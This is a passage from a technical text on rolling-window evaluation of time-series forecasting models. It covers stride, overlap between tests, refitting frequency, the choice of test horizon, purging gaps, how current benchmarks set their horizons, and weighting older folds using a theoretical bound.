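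Neither γ nor η is known in practice, so Capponi and colleagues compare all the combinations of model and training window on past data. For the returns of 17 US industries, the candidates were linear models and random forests with various settings, trained on windows from one month to the whole history. Their procedure, ATOMS, draws one candidate at random and compares it with each of the others. The candidates that beat it go on to the next round, and the search ends when none does. The expected number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of candidates, whereas comparing every pair would take far more.

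ATOMS compares models in pairs, testing both models in a pair on the same stretch of past data. It chooses the stretch separately for each pair, weighing the noise in a short stretch against signs that the difference between the models has changed over a longer one. If data from different periods are independent, the selected model's error is, with high probability, within a constant and logarithmic factors of the bound for the best combination of model and window.

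From 1990 to 2016, ATOMS had an average R² of 0.049, measured against a forecast of zero. Selecting from the same kinds of candidates by their errors over the whole past gave 0.043, and five-fold cross-validation on the latest 36 months gave 0.035. Going from 0.043 to 0.049 lowers the squared error by only about 0.6%. Among the fixed stretches, the latest 32 months worked best in the 1990 recession, the latest 128 months in 2001 and the whole past in 2008. ATOMS did better than all three in each recession, though its lead was very small in the last two.

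For these comparisons, Capponi and colleagues randomly set aside a fifth of the trading days in each month for validation and trained on the rest, whereas a rolling-window test validates only on days after the training period. A model trained on the whole history has therefore been trained on other days from every month in which it is scored, while a model trained on the latest four months has not. This gives long training windows an advantage whenever the comparison goes far back. It can affect which model wins, but the reported R² comes from the following month, which none of the candidates had trained on.

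## The stride: how far the origin moves between tests

A shorter stride gives more tests from the same data, but the test windows overlap more and the tests take more computation. The stride also determines which weekdays or months the forecasts start from. *The Optimised Theta Method* (2015) treats the stride as a free setting in a general scheme, where a stride of 1 gives the usual rolling-origin test and a stride too long for a second test to fit gives a single split. Hewamalage and colleagues liken skipping origins to using k-fold cross-validation instead of leaving out one observation at a time.

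### How often each observation counts

With s = H, each test window starts where the last one ended, and every observation in the test period counts once. With s = 1, most observations count H times, once at each number of steps ahead from 1 to H. If s is larger than H, some observations never count. On average, an observation counts about H/s times. In the shop example, where H = 28, a stride of 1 gave 608 tests and a stride of 28 gave 22. A stride of 56 gives 11 tests and ignores about half of the days.

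Overlapping tests give less weight to days near the start and end of the test period. With a stride of 1, day 973 is tested 28 times, but day 1,000 is tested only once, as the 28th day after the last origin. If sales changed on day 985, days 985 to 1,000 would account for 2.6% of the errors at a stride of 28 but only 0.8% at a stride of 1.

Strides longer than the horizon are common when each forecast takes a lot of computation or the record is long. *CastFSR* (2026) tests an agent-based forecasting system on hourly electricity prices from 60 origins, 48 hours apart, and scores the next 24 hours each time. This leaves out the 59 days in between. Omitting them may lose less information than their number suggests, because hard days tend to come in runs. If the errors of neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further day, all 119 days carry about as much information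 as 40 independent days, and the 60 tested days about as much as 36.

*Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026) uses a much longer stride. Its five origins are 427 days apart in a record of 1,818 days, and each test lasts ten days. The tests cover only 50 of the 1,718 days after the first origin, so a year-long change could begin and end between two tests.

### What overlapping tests add

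Overlapping tests share part of the future they are trying to predict. For a random walk, the error of the last-value forecast H steps ahead is the sum of the H shocks after the origin. If the next origin is j steps later, the two errors have H − j shocks in common, so their correlation is 1 − j/H. With normally distributed shocks, the correlation between the squared errors is (1 − j/H)². At s = 1, the variance of the average squared error over many tests is therefore larger than for independent tests by a factor of

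1 + 2 Σⱼ (1 − j/H)² = (2H² + 1)/(3H),

where j runs from 1 to H − 1. At H = 12 the factor is 8, so 120 daily origins are worth about 15 independent ones. Non-overlapping tests over the same period give 10, at a twelfth of the cost. If s divides H, the same formula works for longer strides with H/s in place of H:

| Stride | Tests | Variance factor | Worth in independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 8.0 | 15 |
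| 3 | 40 | 2.8 | 14.5 |
| 6 | 20 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 24 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Most of the gain from overlap comes from halving the stride from 12 to 6. Reducing it from 6 to 1 takes six times as much computation and adds the equivalent of less than two independent tests. For long horizons, a stride of 1 is equivalent to at most 1.5 times as many independent tests as a stride of H. The table covers the error exactly 12 steps ahead, but averaging the squared errors over all 12 steps changes little, as the 120 origins are then equivalent to about 16 independent tests.

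The average squared error over the 120 tests has a standard error of 37% of its true value. Treating the tests as independent would give a figure of only 13%, so formal comparisons of forecasts need standard errors that allow for overlap.

The random walk is an unfavourable case because its shocks never fade. In the autoregression with φ = 0.8, a shock loses most of its effect within a few steps, so errors from nearby origins are less correlated. If the forecaster knows φ, the variance factor at H = 12 is 4.4, and 120 daily origins are worth about 27 independent ones. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) gives a general condition for its model: two errors are independent if the periods from forecast date to target date do not overlap, and typically dependent if they do.

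Large test counts can therefore be misleading. *QuitoBench* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on traffic data from the payment platform Alipay, uses a stride of 1, whereas the earlier benchmark GIFT-Eval uses a stride of H and at most 20 windows per series. Xue, Zhu and colleagues argue that with one or two windows, a score depends too much on where the windows fall, and that their denser scheme gives far more stable estimates for each series.

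The first point is right, but the second depends on the horizon. For hourly series and H = 48, their scheme gives 1,489 windows from about 1,536 test points. If traffic behaved like a random walk, these windows would provide about as much information as 47 independent tests, compared with 32 from non-overlapping windows. At H = 512, the ten-minute series have about 590 test points and 79 windows, which all share the same 434 points. Together, these windows would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent tests. No stride can get much information about a 512-step forecast from 590 points.

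*Real-time VaR Calculations for Crypto Derivatives in kdb+/q* (2023) tries to reduce the overlap after the forecasts were made. It tests 413 one-day forecasts of value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. The forecasts were made hourly over 19 days. Sorting them into 24 groups, one for each hour of the day, would have removed the overlap within each group, but several groups would have contained no large losses to test. The paper instead uses six groups of nearly 70, with forecasts six hours apart. For a random walk, neighbouring errors within a group would still have a correlation of 0.75.

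*Greykite* recommends a stride of 1 for the most comprehensive evaluation. For hourly or minute-by-minute data, it recommends a longer stride with fewer tests to save computing time. If the aim is only to estimate the average error, a stride of about half the horizon keeps most of the information. More origins are still useful for breaking down the errors by season or weekday.

### Overlap in the training data

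A stride of H removes the overlap between test windows but not between training windows. In the shop example, training windows 28 days apart share 337 of their 365 days. If an unusual month skews the fitted coefficients, it will skew them in much the same way for about a year of tests. Training windows stop overlapping only when the stride reaches w, and 1,000 days contain just two separate windows of 365.

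Neighbouring tests repeat much of the same fitting error, so adding tests close together does little to average it out. This hardly matters for a simple model, because little of its error comes from fitting. It matters more for a regression like the earlier one with 20 predictors and 50 training observations, where fitting accounts for 0.69 of the expected MSFE of 1.69.

Velichko and Mahmoud (2026), in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, take this into account when they interpret their results. They asked whether past Google searches help predict epidemic data, and the reverse. They fitted and tested models within 400-day windows and moved the window forward one day at a time, so neighbouring windows shared 399 days. The data on "covid test" searches and the share of positive tests covered 834 days, which gave 435 windows. In 72% of these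 windows, adding the searches increased their measure of how the spread of errors changes with the horizon.

The 72% is about 313 windows, but 834 days contain only two non-overlapping 400-day periods. Velichko and Mahmoud therefore interpret the 72% as an indication of how long the effect lasted, and warn against counting the windows as independent replications.

### Strides that match the calendar

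A stride of 7 days always starts the forecasts on the same weekday, and a stride of 12 months always starts them in the same month. Suppose one-day-ahead forecasts have an expected squared error of 4 for Saturdays and 1 for every other day. The average over the week is 1.43. With a stride of 7, a forecaster who starts on a Friday will estimate 4, and one who starts on a Sunday will estimate 1, no matter how many years of data they use.

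With longer horizons, every weekday may be tested equally often, but a stride of seven days still means that each step ahead always falls on the same weekday. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, tested forecasts for 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq, with H = 30 and s = 7. All 48 origins were Sundays. For a combination of seven models, the scaled error rose from 0.64 one day ahead to 0.83 thirty days ahead, with peaks at days 5, 12, 19 and 26. These were all Fridays, the main day of the weekend there, when electricity use is higher and less regular.

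Someone who didn't know the origins were Sundays might conclude that forecasts are worse five days ahead than six. Similarly, the pretrained model Chronos-2 was significantly better than all 23 alternatives one day ahead, but every one of those forecasts was for a Monday. The averages over the first seven days avoid this problem because they include each day of the week once per origin.

Changing the stride slightly can stop each forecast horizon from always falling on the same weekday. If a season has P time steps, a stride of s gives P/gcd(s, P) different starting positions. With P = 7, strides of 7, 14 and 28 give one starting weekday, while strides of 6, 8 and 27 give all seven. In Neupane's test period of 359 days, a stride of 8 would give 42 origins, six on each weekday. With monthly data, a stride of 6 puts origins in only two months of the year, while a stride of 5 or 7 eventually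 reaches all twelve.

Starting every test forecast on the same weekday is correct if the forecasts used in practice will also start on that day. A shop that orders stock every fourth Monday needs to know the error of forecasts made on Mondays, whereas rotating the start through the week would measure the average error across weekdays. A fixed weekday is misleading if the shop will forecast every day, or if it mistakes differences between weekdays for the effect of a longer horizon.

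Longer strides also leave more to chance when a series changes abruptly. In the Erbil test, the scaled error over the first week was 0.49 from the origin of 24 November 2024 and 1.17 from the next origin, 1 December, as the heating season suddenly began. With a stride of 28 days, only one of the four possible sets of origins would include 1 December. In an average of twelve tests, replacing 0.49 with 1.17 adds 0.06, more than five times the difference in first-week error between Chronos-2 and exponential smoothing. But every method missed the change, so it would affect the estimated error more than the ranking.

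### Testing often and refitting seldom

Moving the origin does not require refitting the model. In *Hopformer* (2026), the parameters stay fixed throughout the test period. Neupane refitted the statistical and tree-based models at every fourth origin (every 28 days) and trained the neural networks once.

This greatly reduces the computing time for a short stride when most of that time goes to fitting. With daily origins and a refit every 28 days, the shop needs 22 fits for 608 tests, the same number as with a stride of 28 and a refit at every origin. For pretrained models, computing time depends on the number of forecasts instead, but it can be short. Chronos-2 took 8.5 seconds for all 48 origins in Erbil, so daily origins would have taken about a minute. AutoARIMA took 17 minutes even with the reduced refitting.

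A stride equal to the refitting interval tests only freshly fitted models. Suppose the shop forecasts one day ahead every day but updates its estimate of mean sales only every 28 days. In the earlier example of a drifting mean, with σ² = 1 and q = 0.01, a fresh estimate from 17 observations has an MSFE of 1.12. The MSFE rises by 0.01 for each day since the last update, so it averages 1.26 over the 28 days. A test with a stride of 28 days would estimate 1.12. A test with daily origins and the same refitting schedule would estimate 1.26.

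How much accuracy is lost through infrequent retraining depends on the models and the data. The retail studies already mentioned provide the most detailed measurements for global models. In the first, Zanotti used a stride of 1 and expanding training windows, with horizons of 28 days for the Walmart series and 13 weeks for the online sellers. For the daily series, infrequent retraining reduced the accuracy of prediction intervals more than that of point forecasts, but even without any retraining, the intervals' accuracy fell by less than 5 to 6%.

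The savings were much larger. Retraining every two weeks instead of every week roughly halved computing time, monthly retraining often cut it by 75%, and training only once cut it by 90%. For neural networks on the daily data, the saving levelled off at about 50%. For a retailer of Walmart's size, at $3.50 per hour of computing, Zanotti estimated an average cost for daily data of $750,000 with weekly retraining and about $250,000 without retraining.

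*The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025) repeated the experiment with averages of two to five models. Without retraining, the ensembles of the fastest models lost less than 2% of their point accuracy on the daily data and less than 3% on the weekly data. Combining models multiplies the computing time of each refit. With weekly retraining on the daily data, XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, took 4.3 hours, while the five most accurate models together took 31 hours. The average of those five was also slightly less accurate than XGBoost alone.

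*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* adds daily series from the M4 forecasting competition and measures how much the forecast for a given date changes from one origin to the next. This requires overlapping test windows, so a stride of 1 is useful here for more than estimating the error. Point forecasts were generally as stable or more stable when models were retrained less often. The study suggests retraining every 21 to 30 days for daily data and at intervals of up to eight weeks for weekly data.

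This advice doesn't apply to a forecaster who fits a separate model to each series. The two local methods in the study, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, lost accuracy steadily as retraining became less frequent.

It may not carry over to short rolling windows either. The daily series had at least 730 training observations and the windows expanded, so a month of new sales added at most about 4% to each series' training data. In a 60-day rolling window, a month of new data replaces half of the old. The evidence over time is also thinner than the number of series suggests, because all 15,053 weekly series share the same 52-week test year. With H = 13, that year gives 40 origins but only four non-overlapping test windows.

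When refitting at every origin takes too much computation, these results support keeping the origins and refitting a global model about once a month, provided that demand is stable and the training history is long. If the series may be drifting, the forecaster can check whether errors rise as the model ages by grouping the test errors by days since the last refit. This requires a stride shorter than the refitting interval, and each group should include tests from the whole period so that a difficult month is not mistaken for the effect of an old model. If errors do rise with the model's age, refitting more often is probably worth the extra computation, which the forecaster can offset by lengthening the stride towards H.

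## The test horizon

The test horizon H should match the future period that a decision depends on. If a shop orders stock every 28 days and the goods arrive at once, it needs forecasts for days 1 to 28 after the origin, so H = 28. If delivery takes a week, an order placed today has to last from day 8 to day 35. The shop tests with g = 7 and H = 28, which leaves the first week out of the score because the order can't affect it.

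The error measure should also fit the decision. A forecast that is one unit too low on each of 28 days has the same MSFE as one whose errors alternate between 1 and −1. But the first leaves the shop 28 units short, while the second gets the total right. A shop that places one order for the whole period should therefore score both the daily forecasts and their 28-day total.

### How the error grows with the horizon

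Testing at the wrong horizon gives the wrong error estimate and can also lead to the wrong training length. If the forecast is again the mean of the last w observations, and the true mean follows a random walk with step variance q, each step ahead after the first adds another random step to the error. The MSFE at exactly H steps ahead therefore exceeds the one-step MSFE by (H − 1)q. With σ² = 1, q = 0.01 and w = 17, the MSFE rises from 1.12 at one step to 1.23 at 12 steps and 1.39 at 28.

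The added term does not depend on w, so the best window is 17 observations at every horizon. A forecaster who tuned w on one-step forecasts would choose the right window for a forecast 28 days ahead but would underestimate its error.

Under a steady trend of slope b, the horizon changes the best window as well. The mean of the last w observations describes the middle of the window, which lies (w − 1)/2 steps before the origin, and the target lies H steps after it. The forecast is therefore off by b(H + (w − 1)/2), and

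MSFE = σ² + σ²/w + b²(H + (w − 1)/2)².

With σ² = 1 and b = 0.05, the best window falls from 9 observations at H = 1 to 5 at H = 12. The expected squared error includes the square of the bias, so adding older observations increases the error more when the forecast already lags far behind the series.

| Steps ahead | MSFE, w = 5 | MSFE, w = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
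| 12 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Average of steps 1 to 12 | 1.41 | 1.42 |

A forecaster who tunes w one step ahead and then forecasts 12 steps ahead gets an MSFE of 1.75 instead of 1.69, a small loss. Expecting an MSFE of 1.17 at 12 steps ahead would be a much larger mistake.

For a method that fits a straight line to the window, more data is instead better at long horizons, as long as the slope is stable, because the forecast error from a misestimated slope grows the further the line extends. With w = 20, estimation error adds 0.22 to the MSFE one step ahead and 0.75 at 12 steps. With w = 50, it adds 0.08 and 0.15.

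### Multi-step forecasts and frozen models

A forecaster can test a model on a block of 100 observations in two ways. The first is to predict all 100 values from one origin, without seeing any of the outcomes. The second is to fit the model once and then make 100 one-step forecasts, each using all the data up to the previous observation. The first test has H = 100. The second has H = 1 and a stride of 1, with a model that gets older throughout the block. In Tashman's terms, the forecaster in the second test updates the model but does not recalibrate it.

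The same model can get very different scores from these two tests. In the autoregression with φ fixed at 0.8, a forecaster who knows φ has an MSFE of 1 for one-step forecasts anywhere in the block. When all the forecasts are made from a single origin, the MSFE is 1 at the first step, 2.05 at the third, and nearly 2.78, the variance of the series, from about the twelfth step onward. Its average over the block is 2.73.

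Simple benchmarks need to be forecast from the same origins and over the same horizons as the models. Hewamalage and colleagues plot the naive forecast of a random walk from a fixed origin, where it is a flat line, and from a rolling origin, where it follows the series one step behind. If the steps have variance 1, the expected mean squared error over 100 observations is 50.5 for the flat line and 1 for the rolling forecast. A model that makes one-step forecasts would therefore look far better than the flat line even if it had no skill.

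Freezing a model also adds error when the series drifts. As in the earlier example with a refit every 28 days, the MSFE for the drifting mean rises by q with each step since the last fit. Over a block of 100 observations this adds q(99/2) on average, or about 0.5 at q = 0.01. With w = 17, the MSFE averages 1.62 over the block and reaches 2.11 at its end. A forecaster who refits daily would have an MSFE of 1.12 throughout, so the frozen test overstates that forecaster's error by 44%.

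Some published comparisons refit one group of models but train another only once. Javeri, Toutiaee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Neural Networks for Time-Series Forecasting using Data Augmentation and AutoML*, forecast daily COVID-19 deaths in the United States from a series of 376 days. They refitted the statistical models every five days on a training window of constant length. They trained the neural networks once, on the first 60% of the series, and used them for the remaining 150 days or so. A basic network had an error of 15.9% one day ahead, compared with 15.4% for the best statistical model. That gap is too small to show which type of model is better when one was trained up to five months before the other.

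Freezing a model during testing is less of a problem when the goal is to compare models whose training data ends on the same day. Velichko and Mahmoud compare models with and without an extra data source in this way. They train both on the first 60% of each 400-day window and test on the rest, so some forecasts come from models whose training data ended about 160 days earlier. The measured errors would still be a poor estimate of the errors someone would get by refitting every day.

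### Reporting each step ahead separately

Hewamalage and colleagues warn that a long test horizon combines very different forecasts. The latest values may matter most one step ahead, but at 400 steps they may be irrelevant and only trend and seasonality help. A method or input that works at one of these distances can be useless at the other. For example, Velichko and Mahmoud cite a study in which internet searches improved forecasts of US hospital admissions one and two weeks ahead, but helped less at two weeks.

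An average over all the steps can hide such differences. In the trend table, the two windows have almost the same average MSFE, although w = 9 is better up to five steps ahead and w = 5 is better from six steps onwards. With separate results for each step, the forecaster could use w = 9 for the first five days and w = 5 for the rest, much as *Sliding simulation* uses different methods for different steps.

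The COVID-19 forecasts show a clearer reversal. The table gives the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome. ARIMA predicts from past values after differencing, and SARIMA adds terms for the weekly pattern.

| Days ahead | Last value | ARIMA | SARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.75 | 16.80 | 15.40 |
| 4 | 50.44 | 18.70 | 18.80 |
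| 7 | 17.36 | 18.50 | 19.40 |
| 14 | 24.05 | 24.10 | 25.40 |
| Average of days 1 to 14 | 38.21 | 21.29 | 21.48 |

Repeating the last value is by far the least accurate of the three methods on average, but the most accurate seven days ahead. The recorded deaths followed a weekly pattern, so a value from the same weekday is a good guide even if a value from four days earlier is not. The method's advantage at seven days may be larger than it looks, because Javeri and colleagues used the test errors to choose the number of past values in the other two models separately for each horizon. This makes those models look better than they would in real use.

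SARIMA forecasts better than ARIMA one to three days ahead, but ARIMA has the slightly lower average error. A hospital that plans two days ahead would therefore pick the worse model if it chose by average error.

To compare results at different steps, the forecaster should use the same origins for all of them. With w = 365 and a stride of 1, the shop's 1,000 days allow 635 one-step forecasts but only 608 forecasts 28 days ahead, because the data end less than 28 days after the last 27 origins. If the method did badly from those 27 origins, the one-step error would look too large relative to the 28-day error.

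Even with common origins, the outcomes fall on different dates. The shop's one-step errors would cover days 366 to 973, and its 28-step errors days 393 to 1,000. A change in volatility on day 985 would then affect only the errors of the longer forecasts. This has little effect on a comparison of methods at the same step, provided they are all tested on the same dates. Javeri and colleagues did not quite do this. At h steps ahead, they dropped the last h − 1 days from the networks' tests but kept them for the statistical models. At 14 days ahead, the networks were therefore not tested on 13 of the roughly 150 test days.

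Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, used common origins to measure how pretrained models lose accuracy as the horizon grows. They tested 21 model versions on 23 tasks, placing the origins 720 steps apart and scoring the first 48, 96, 192, 336 and 720 observations after each one. They divided each model's error by that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. In their fitted formula, this ratio rises by about 3% each time the horizon doubles, or 12% from 48 steps to 720. The models' own errors may grow faster, since the naive forecast can also get worse at longer horizons. Because the origins are 720 steps apart, the 48-step scores use only one in fifteen of the available test observations.

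### The gap for direct multi-step training

A forecaster can reach H steps ahead by training a one-step model and feeding its forecasts back in as inputs. This recursive approach needs no special gap, because each training outcome comes one step after its inputs. Direct training instead fits the model to predict each value from the data available H steps earlier. It requires a gap, because the model can only be trained on outcomes already known at the forecast origin.

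Suppose the shop makes a table with one row per day. Each row contains what the shop knew that day and the outcome to predict, which is its sales 28 days later. At the forecast origin on day 365, the last usable training row is the one for day 337, whose outcome is the sales on day 365. The row for day 365 supplies the inputs for the forecast. The 27 rows for days 338 to 364 have outcomes after the origin, so a forecaster who splits the table by row must leave them out, which gives g = H − 1. The gap is unnecessary if the forecaster first cuts the series at the origin and then builds the training examples from what remains.

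Without the gap, the test can greatly understate the forecast error. Suppose the outcome is total sales over the next 28 days, and daily sales are independent with a constant mean and a variance of 1. The outcome in the training row for day 364 covers days 365 to 392, so it shares 27 days with the test outcome, which covers days 366 to 393. A method that repeats the latest total in its training table would have an expected squared error of 2. With the correct gap, the latest total covers days 338 to 365, and the expected squared error is 56.

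Marcos López de Prado, who developed purged cross-validation for finance in 2017, uses the term purging for removing such rows. His method can also include an embargo, which leaves out some observations after each test block. An embargo makes sense in k-fold cross-validation, where the model trains on data from both sides of the block. In a rolling-window test, all the training data come before the test window, so the forecaster only has to purge the end of the training window.

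Direct training also leaves fewer examples in a short window. With w = 60 and the last seven values as inputs, a one-step model has 53 training examples, while a model that predicts 28 steps ahead has 26. The missing examples are the most recent, which are often the most useful when the relation between inputs and outcomes drifts. A network that predicts all the steps at once loses them even for its one-step forecasts. Javeri and colleagues trained their networks to predict 14 days together, so each training example needed 14 known outcomes, and the networks couldn't use the latest 13 one-day outcomes to learn one-day forecasting.

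### Longer horizons leave fewer tests

The longer the horizon, the fewer separate tests fit into the same data. The table shows this for the shop with w = 365 and s = H. The last column gives the standard error of the MSFE at the final step as a share of the true MSFE, assuming the forecast errors are normally distributed and independent across windows.

| H | Test windows | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
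| 7 | 90 | 15% |
| 28 | 22 | 30% |
| 90 | 7 | 53% |
| 180 | 3 | 82% |
| 365 | 1 | 141% |

Overlapping the tests adds at most the equivalent of 50% more tests. Shortening the training window doesn't help much either. At H = 180, cutting w from 365 to 180 days raises the number of windows from three to four, but the test then measures the error of a model trained on half as much data.

A longer horizon also means that the most recent test starts earlier. With no gap, the last possible origin is H steps before the end of the data. In a 1,000-day series, that is day 993 for a seven-day forecast but day 820 for a 180-day forecast. If the series changed on day 900, no model in the 180-day test would have trained on data from after the change, although the deployed model would.

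With so few tests at 180 days, a forecaster could extrapolate the error from tests at 28 days, but this requires knowing how the series changes. For the window mean, each step adds the same amount to the MSFE under random drift, but under a steady trend each step adds more than the last. It is safer to report the few 180-day results alongside the more precise results at shorter steps, and to treat the 180-day estimate as rough.

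### How current benchmarks set the horizon

Benchmarks for pretrained models have to set horizons for many series at once, usually without a particular decision in mind. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) mostly sets a short horizon based on the data's frequency and field, but keeps the established horizons for well-known datasets such as M4. Where a dataset also has medium and long tasks, their horizons are 10 and 15 times the short one. For hourly data, the three horizons are typically 48, 480 and 720 steps. The test windows do not overlap and cover roughly the last 10% of each series.

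Dai and colleagues give the exact rule for the number of test windows. In the notation used here, with T as the length of the shortest series in the dataset, it is

K = min(20, max(1, ceil(0.1T/H))),

where ceil means rounding up. Long tasks can therefore depend on very few windows. *GIFT-Eval* includes a series of 8,834 observations from a business application, recorded every ten seconds. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) lists 15 test windows for it at H = 60, two at H = 600 and one at H = 900. The only long test is a single stretch of two and a half hours.

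The limit of 20 windows also means that tests at different horizons cover different dates. For a year of weather data recorded every ten minutes, the rule gives 20 windows at H = 48 and eight at H = 720. The H = 48 tests cover the last week or so, while the H = 720 tests cover the last 40 days. A model that does worse at H = 720 may be worse at long forecasts, or the weather in the earlier weeks may have been harder for it to predict.

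The differences between datasets are larger still. Aksu and colleagues ranked each model on all 97 tasks, with 1 as the best. On the short tasks, the large version of Moirai, a pretrained model, had an average rank of 5.4, compared with 6.9 for PatchTST, a neural network trained separately on each dataset. On the long tasks, PatchTST averaged 4.4 and Moirai 6.8. The overall averages, 5.7 for PatchTST and 6.0 for Moirai, don't show this reversal. But the 55 short tasks include daily, monthly and yearly series that have no long version, so the reversal may partly reflect differences in the data rather than the horizon. Two other pretrained models, TimesFM and Chronos, declined sharply at longer horizons, which Aksu and colleagues attribute to recursive forecasting, because it lets errors accumulate. Those were 2024 versions, and newer models may behave differently.

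The set of tasks has stayed the same size since then. According to *Tafsut* (2026), the *GIFT-Eval* archive of 24 November 2026 contained 97 tasks and 371,330 test windows. Other benchmarks have adopted *GIFT-Eval*'s horizons. *This Time is Different* (2025) describes BOOM, a collection of monitoring data from computer systems that uses the same multiples of 10 and 15. BOOM has 2,807 series and 7,416 combinations of series and horizon, fewer than three per series, because some series are too short for the longer tasks. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), an offshoot for forecasting with contextual information, has 10,000 test cases with horizons from 30 to 900 steps. About two thirds of the cases have short horizons and only 13% have long ones.

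Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It's TIME*, criticise both fixed horizons and horizons that simply scale with the frequency of the data. A standard horizon of 720 steps is 30 days for hourly data but almost two years for daily data. QuitoBench, by Xue and colleagues, has a similar problem, as its middle horizon of 288 steps is two days for the ten-minute series and twelve days for the hourly ones. For the TIME benchmark, Qiao and colleagues instead set horizons by how people would use the forecasts, with help from experts and a language model. High-frequency datasets get three horizons, and others get one.

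TIME also uses a test period that covers complete seasonal cycles and divides it into as many non-overlapping windows as fit. One of its datasets records water quality in Darwin, Australia, every 15 minutes. *TS-ICL* (2026) lists 3,780 test windows for four-hour forecasts, 630 for one-day forecasts and 210 for three-day forecasts. These totals combine 42 variables, so each variable has 90, 15 and 5 windows, all from the same 15 days. Using the same days makes the horizons easier to compare than in *GIFT-Eval*. But the 210 three-day windows cover only five separate periods, and a storm in one of them could affect many variables at once.

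*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses only one horizon per dataset, because repeating a dataset at several horizons creates correlated tasks that add little information. Its horizons are meant to reflect realistic needs, such as 168 steps for hourly energy demand and 30 for daily retail sales. The current version has 100 tasks and allows up to 20 windows for datasets with fewer than 10 series, up to 10 windows for those with 10 to 2,000 series, and one for larger datasets. The first test window must follow at least 2H + 1 observations, which is just over two weeks of data for the energy forecasts.

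A single window saves computation on a large dataset, but the same shock may affect thousands of series tested from the same date. The confidence intervals in *fev-bench* don't measure this risk directly, because Shchur and colleagues calculate them by resampling tasks without changing the windows within each task. The intervals show whether a model's lead depends on the choice of datasets. A forecaster still needs a rolling test on the series in question to find out whether the lead would hold at other times and at the horizon that matters for a particular decision.

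## How much old test results should count

The usual rolling-window average gives each of the K test windows a weight of 1/K, regardless of its age. In the earlier example, method A's expected error rises from 1 to 4 in the volatile last two of ten windows, and method B's rises from 1.5 to 2.5. With equal weights, the forecaster picks A, although B will be better if the volatility lasts. If each window instead gets 0.8 times the weight of the one after it, the last two windows carry 40% of the weight, the averages are 2.2 for A and 1.9 for B, and the forecaster picks B.

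Both weighted averages are still below the errors of 4 and 2.5 the forecaster should expect next, so the weights lead to the right choice of method but still underestimate its error. They also make the averages noisier. Suppose fold k has weight pₖ, the weights sum to 1, and the errors of different folds are independent with equal variance. The weighted average is then as noisy as an unweighted average of 1/Σpₖ² folds, which here is about seven instead of ten.

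In *New Techniques to Perform Cross-Validation for Time Series Models*, Vamsikrishna and Gijo (2024) found that exponential fold weights did better than a more general weighting scheme on cryptocurrency prices. It is hard to tell from one market when such weights help. Baranovski addresses that question by proving an upper bound on how much a forecaster can lose by choosing the wrong model.

### A bound on the loss from a wrong choice

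In Baranovski's setup, data arrive in T periods, and each period supplies a batch of observations, such as a year's sample of workers. For simplicity, let every batch have the same size B. Each fold trains on w periods and tests on the next H, with a stride of one period, so K = T − w − H + 1. The forecaster picks the configuration λ with the lowest weighted average error, refits it on the latest w periods and uses it in period T + 1. A configuration is everything fixed before fitting, such as the choice of predictor. The bound rests on these assumptions:

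- All observations are independent, both within and between periods.
- The loss on any observation lies between 0 and a known maximum M.
- There are finitely many configurations, J in total, and the forecaster fixes the fold weights before seeing the data.
- As the training data grow, each fitted model approaches the best model of its kind, with a gap of order C/√n for n observations.
- The distributions of periods t and t′ differ by at most L|t − t′|^α in total variation, where α is between 0 and 1.

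Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If L = 0.01 and α = 1, the probability of any event, such as sales above 200, can change by at most one percentage point per period.

Let R(λ) be the expected loss in period T + 1 of the model that configuration λ would produce if trained on unlimited data from the last w periods. The deployment error also includes the noise from fitting on limited data. The best configuration is λ*, the selected one is λ̂, and the excess error is R(λ̂) − R(λ*).

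Because λ̂ has the lowest score, its excess error is at most the amount by which the score understates its error plus the amount by which it overstates the error of λ*. Four distances limit these two amounts:

- q, between the deployment period and the final training window
- uₖ, between fold k's test window and the final training window
- bₖ, between fold k's test window and its own training window
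- rₖ, between the deployment period and fold k's training window

Each is an average of L|t − t′|^α over the periods involved, with every term capped at 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(λ̂) − R(λ*) ≤ Σₖ pₖ min(M, M(q + uₖ)) + Σₖ pₖ min(M, M(bₖ + rₖ) + E) + Z√(Σₖ pₖ²),

where E = C/√(wB) + M√(2 ln(6K/δ)/(wB)) is the estimation term and Z = M√(ln(3J/δ)/(2B)) + M√(ln(3/δ)/(2B)) measures the noise in the test results. The estimation term is the same for every fold, because all folds train on the same amount of data. Choosing the weights is therefore mainly a trade-off between drift and noise.

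### Why equal weights give no protection on a long record

With L = 0.01, α = 1, w = 5 and H = 1, the four distances for the newest fold add up to 0.12, so the drift terms come to 0.12M. For a fold 50 periods older, they come to 1.08M, which is already useless because the loss from any choice is at most M.

A test window's contribution reaches the cap in both sums once the window ends at least L^(−1/α) periods (here 100) before the final training window begins. With T = 1,000, this applies to 891 of the 995 folds, and the equally weighted drift terms total 1.91M. Their total already passes M at a record length of about 100 periods. Beyond that length, the theory no longer rules out the worst possible choice under equal weights, though equal weights may still choose well on long records.

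At the other extreme, the forecaster can use only the last fold, a single split at the end of the data. The noise factor √(Σpₖ²) is 1/√K for equal weights and 1 for a single fold, so the noise term becomes √K times as large. Geometric weights, which give each fold ρ times the weight of the next, lie in between. Baranovski suggests the half-life rule ρ = 2^(−1/w), which halves a fold's weight every w periods and needs no estimate of the drift. The table shows the result of each choice for T = 1,000.

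| Weights | Drift terms, as a multiple of M | Noise factor |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.91 | 0.03 |
| Half-life rule, ρ = 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
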